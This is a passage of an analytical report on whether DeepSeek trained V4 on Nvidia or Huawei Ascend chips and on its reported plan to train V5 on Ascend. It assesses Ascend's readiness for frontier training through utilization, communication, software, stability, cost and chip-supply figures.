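- DeepSeek checked its TileLang kernels against handwritten CUDA versions and designed them so that the results could match bit for bit.
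- It built the training framework on the one it had developed for V3, which it trained on Nvidia chips.
- The framework uses FP8 arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't support natively, and the 950DT wasn't due until months after V4 came out.

An article in the Chinese outlet 36Kr, partly translated by ChinaTalk, complicates this a little. Zhou Xinyu writes that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training framework from Nvidia to Ascend, and that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider told Zhou that the company was "re-adapting to chips" at the time. This supports the Financial Times's account of R2, possibly from a different source, though the insider may have known the published story. The translated passage doesn't say whether DeepSeek completed the move. ChinaTalk concludes that V4 "was still trained on Nvidia chips", but elsewhere in its article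 says only that the model "probably" relied on them.

It is even less clear which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. ChinaTalk describes the company as stuck with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, while the US official said it used Blackwell chips. DeepInfer supports Blackwell, so DeepSeek's engineers presumably had access to some of these chips. But they could have rented them abroad, and the code is also meant for outside developers, many of whom use Blackwell.

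DeepSeek very probably did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips. Smuggled Blackwells could plausibly have supplied the computing power, but the only public evidence for this is statements by unnamed people.

### The plan for V5

On 3 November 2026, STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says the outlet cited multiple industry sources, and that Ascend chips had until then mainly run finished DeepSeek models. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), published in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, describes the Ascend 950 as the "core training hardware" for V5. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) says the plan includes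 pre-training.

These articles all appeared within a day of the first report and may repeat it, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The word "core" also doesn't rule out DeepSeek using Nvidia chips for some of the work.

The plan would reverse the division of August 2025, under which DeepSeek kept Nvidia chips for its largest models. It also fits poorly with the unverified July transcript in which Liang reportedly talked about relying on Nvidia. But it is consistent with the release of the Ascend kernels in September and the use of the 950DT in production. According to Radar Digital, the plan still lacked official confirmation on 4 November.

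## How ready is Ascend for frontier training?

Training V5 on Ascend would be a much harder test of the chips than anything DeepSeek is known to have done with them. In 2025, industry sources told the Financial Times that Huawei's chips trailed Nvidia's in stability, connection speed and software. Measurements published since then suggest that software and limited memory cause more delay than connection speed does. Stability is the hardest to judge because the best-documented test of it was very short.

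Ascend's readiness also depends on the task. It can post-train a model close to the frontier, and Huawei has used it to train its own large model from scratch. It is much less clear that anyone can train on Ascend as quickly and cheaply as on Nvidia's chips.

### Measuring how well a cluster is used

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak speed used for the model's own arithmetic. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication.

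MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

MFU falls when chips wait for data, and also when they repeat calculations to save memory.

Teams count operations differently, so their MFU figures aren't strictly comparable. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts each kind of operation separately and reports that this arithmetic made up 26.5% of the total for a small model trained on Ascend. MFU also leaves out time lost to crashes if engineers measure it only on steps that finish.

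### Post-training V4-Pro on the 910C

*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) describes how a team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on 910C chips. The team reached an MFU of 11.67% with openly available training recipes, and 34.22% after reworking the software. A run that takes ten days at the higher MFU would take about 29 days at the lower one.

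The training also made V4-Pro better at operations research, as the team intended. Here that means turning problems such as scheduling or choosing warehouse sites into equations that a solver can handle. The model's average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, and its performance on general tests stayed about the same or improved.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites a Shenzhen government post that put the cluster at 1,000 or more Huawei chips. The post listed four partners, including Huawei but not DeepSeek. With Huawei as a partner, the team probably had more help than an ordinary customer would get.

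This is strong evidence that Ascend can post-train a model of this size. V4-Pro was also close to the frontier, since DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months. But the Shenzhen team's post-training included only further training on specialist documents and fine-tuning on worked examples. The team left reinforcement learning for later. DeepSeek relied on that method to post-train V4, and it is harder to run because it mixes inference with training.

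### Links between chips

Before the team optimized anything, communication took 52.2% of the time the chips spent running kernels. The table shows what they were sending.

| Traffic | Seconds | Share of communication |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results within a layer, plus gradients and parameters (tensor and data parallelism) | 19.71 | 48.4% |
| Results passed from one group of layers to the next (pipeline parallelism) | 14.95 | 36.7% |
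| Tokens sent to experts and back (expert parallelism) | 5.91 | 14.5% |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.4% |

Much of the time in these figures had causes other than Huawei's links. Chips spent most of the pipeline time waiting for an earlier group of layers to finish its work, and faster links wouldn't have helped with that.

The traffic within layers was partly a memory problem. The 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and the team treats each processor as a separate device. To fit V4-Pro into so little memory, a simple setup has to split each layer's matrices across four devices, which must then keep exchanging partial results. The team made several changes:

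- It split the attention layers across two devices instead of four and kept each expert whole.
- It moved the optimizer's data (the running averages and precise parameter copies used for updates) to the host computer's memory, and loaded each piece while the chip was updating the one before.
- It gave each device several smaller slices of the model, which shortened the waits between groups of layers.

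Memory still limited the team's choices. The team rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that hides expert traffic well, because it would have required each device to hold about twice as many parameters and gradients. The devices were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes of memory.

Expert traffic was the smallest of the main categories, which is what DeepSeek's balance rule for V4-Pro predicts. For each token sent to an expert, the chips perform 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the width of the token's representation and *d* is the width of the expert. They send *h* numbers to the expert at one byte each and get *h* numbers back at two bytes each, or 3*h* bytes in total. If C is a chip's peak speed and B is its bandwidth, the arithmetic takes long enough to hide the communication when:

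C/B ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip with a peak of 1 PFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) therefore needs about 163 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The 910C has a lower peak, but it has no native 8-bit format. If it sends two bytes per number in both directions, the limit falls to 4,608 operations per byte, so it also needs about 163 gigabytes per second. Its links within a supernode carry more than twice that in each direction.

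The rule covers only expert traffic, so it leaves out 85% of the communication in the table. It also assumes that every chip gets an equal share of the tokens and that messages start without delay. DeepSeek also warns that power limits may force a chip to slow down when arithmetic, memory and links all run at full load.

The 950 should reduce some of the remaining overhead. Shan and colleagues describe a new engine in the chip that exchanges data with other chips and adds up the results, which leaves the main cores free for the model's arithmetic.

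### Software

V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token looks up a small selection of earlier entries instead of all of them. This reduces arithmetic, but the selected entries are scattered through memory, and the 910C works best on long continuous blocks. In the kernel for the backward pass of sparse attention, the chip spent most of its time finding, fetching and rearranging entries, and its arithmetic units were active only 9.5% of the time. The kernel took 16.86% of all computing time, more than any other. By contrast, the main matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix units 85% to 95% busy.

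The team found that neighboring tokens select almost the same entries. The original kernel handled one token at a time, so it fetched the shared entries repeatedly. AuraKernel, an AI agent the team built to rewrite kernels and test them on real chips, produced a version that handles several neighboring tokens together and reads the entries in continuous blocks. This made the backward pass of sparse attention, the chip's biggest single bottleneck, only 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast, which cuts its running time by less than a fifth.

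Fixing simpler problems produced larger gains. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, many of which only copied numbers or changed their format. The team combined chains of these into single kernels, which made one part of the forward pass 8.86 times as fast. It also removed an unnecessary conversion from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which had doubled the data moving through memory in that part of the model. AuraKernel made one basic normalization kernel 11.9 times as fast.

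Gains this large mean the original code was using the chip badly. That is encouraging for the hardware, since better software can recover much of the lost speed. But a customer who ran the standard recipe unmodified would have got about a third of the performance, and most companies can't spare a team to rewrite kernels for every new model.

### Stability

*SLAI T-Rex* has a section on long-term stability, but its test used V4-Flash, the smaller model, on 128 devices for 800 steps. The devices are probably 64 whole 910Cs, since the team counts each chip's two processors separately. The run finished with no skipped steps or invalid numbers.

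Each step covered 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the whole run processed about 839 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion, roughly 38,000 times as many. At the MFUs the team measured on V4-Pro, the computation for this run would take only about one to three hours. If each device failed once every 50,000 hours, a cluster of 128 would average 16 days between failures, so a run of a few hours would probably succeed even on fairly unreliable chips.

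The larger V4-Pro post-training run is a better test of scale, but post-training is less numerically demanding than pre-training. It starts from a working model and adjusts it in very small steps, so numerical errors are less likely to build up.

Speed can also conflict with the reproducibility that helps engineers find faults. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. DeepSeek designed V4's training kernels to add in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives the same result and any difference points to a fault. One of the Shenzhen team's fast kernels sometimes adds partial sums in whatever order they arrive, which DeepSeek avoids. To use such kernels for its own training, DeepSeek might have to give up some of the reported speed.

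### Pre-training Huawei's Pangu models

The main evidence on pre-training comes from Huawei itself. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu team, 2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them used for each token, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. These were apparently 910Bs, since the team designed the model for them. MFU was 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips. The model performed about as well as R1, scoring 81.3% against R1's 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test and 64.3% against 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

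Huawei published these results in May 2025, the month DeepSeek had reportedly planned to launch R2. So if DeepSeek did fail to train R2 on Ascend, it probably wasn't because the chips couldn't train a large model at all.

But Huawei had an important advantage, because it could design the model around the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one of the fastest. It made the model's main dimensions multiples of 256, for example, because the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16. In the simulations, a narrower model could be up to 25% slower. DeepSeek would have had to make its own design ideas work on unfamiliar hardware.

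Software changes raised MFU too. The largest single gain came from reducing delays in the host computers, whose ordinary processors send instructions to the Ascend chips. The team also kept most expert traffic inside each server, where the links are much faster, and ran 95% of the communication at the same time as computation.

Huawei has also used Ascend to train a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token (*Pangu Ultra*, 2025), and a smaller mixture-of-experts model (*Pangu Pro MoE*, 2025). The same kinds of optimization raised the smaller model's MFU by 35% relative to its starting point. That model was easier to train because it didn't need the memory-saving methods that the 718-billion-parameter model required. This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek would start with its smaller models, as The Information reported in August 2025.

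### Cost and speed

Tokens per second are easier to compare than MFU. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. DeepSeek's V3 paper reports 2.664 million Nvidia H800 hours for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, nearly the same as Huawei's model, so one H800 did about as much training work as six Ascend chips.

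If the Ascend chips were 910Bs, the difference in peak speed explains only a factor of 2.6. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's more mature software probably explain much of the rest, though the two models also differ in other ways.

The 910C narrows the gap. Pre-training V4-Pro took roughly 9.7 trillion trillion operations. If nothing went wrong, ten thousand 910Cs could do that in about 44 days at an MFU of 34.22%, or 128 days at 11.67%. The same number of H100s would need about 33 days at the higher MFU using 16-bit arithmetic, and less time with 8-bit.

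The 44-day estimate may be too favorable to Ascend. By the rule of six operations per parameter, Huawei's 910Bs reached only about 15% of their peak speed, half the MFU that Huawei reported. Huawei probably counted the arithmetic in attention and may have used a lower peak speed. If the Shenzhen team counted similarly, pre-training V4-Pro on 10,000 910Cs could take nearly three months. Either training time is practical for a company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips, but a competitor with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would finish much sooner and use less electricity.

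All these measurements come from the 910 series, whereas DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on the 950. The 950 has faster links and supports 8-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek's published figures for it, from DeepInfer, cover only inference.

### Chip supply and quality

Ten thousand 910Cs would fill only 26 of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes, and Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these supernodes by September 2026. So China has enough chips for a training run the size of V4-Pro's. It is harder to keep enough of them in one place for months when customers also want them for inference. DeepSeek has already had to limit its V4-Pro service because it couldn't get enough computing power.

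Another problem is that two chips sold as the 950 may differ in both speed and memory. According to Shan and Patel, this is because Huawei sorts both processors and memory into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, while Nvidia sorts only its processors.

Differences in speed between chips matter less for inference, where an operator can group similar chips together. In training, one chip that is 10% slower than the others holds up the whole cluster at every step if it has the same amount of work. Huawei could avoid this by reserving matching chips for training, but that would reduce the number available.

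### Is the ecosystem already mature?

Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". There is a good case for this in inference, because Huawei's software ran V4 on its release day and DeepSeek now serves customers from Ascend chips.

"Mature" seems too strong a word for Ascend as a training platform. Shan and Patel ran their tests on the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing prompts, not for training. They also point out that Huawei has no frontier lab to prove its chips. The standard recipe for post-training V4-Pro reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of only 11.67% on the 910C, a chip that had been available since 2024.

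AMD also had early trouble with V4, so a slow start on a new model isn't unique to Huawei. But Nvidia's customers can draw on many years of other people's experience with large training runs. Few teams outside Huawei have comparable experience with Ascend, so DeepSeek would probably have to solve many of V5's training problems on its own.
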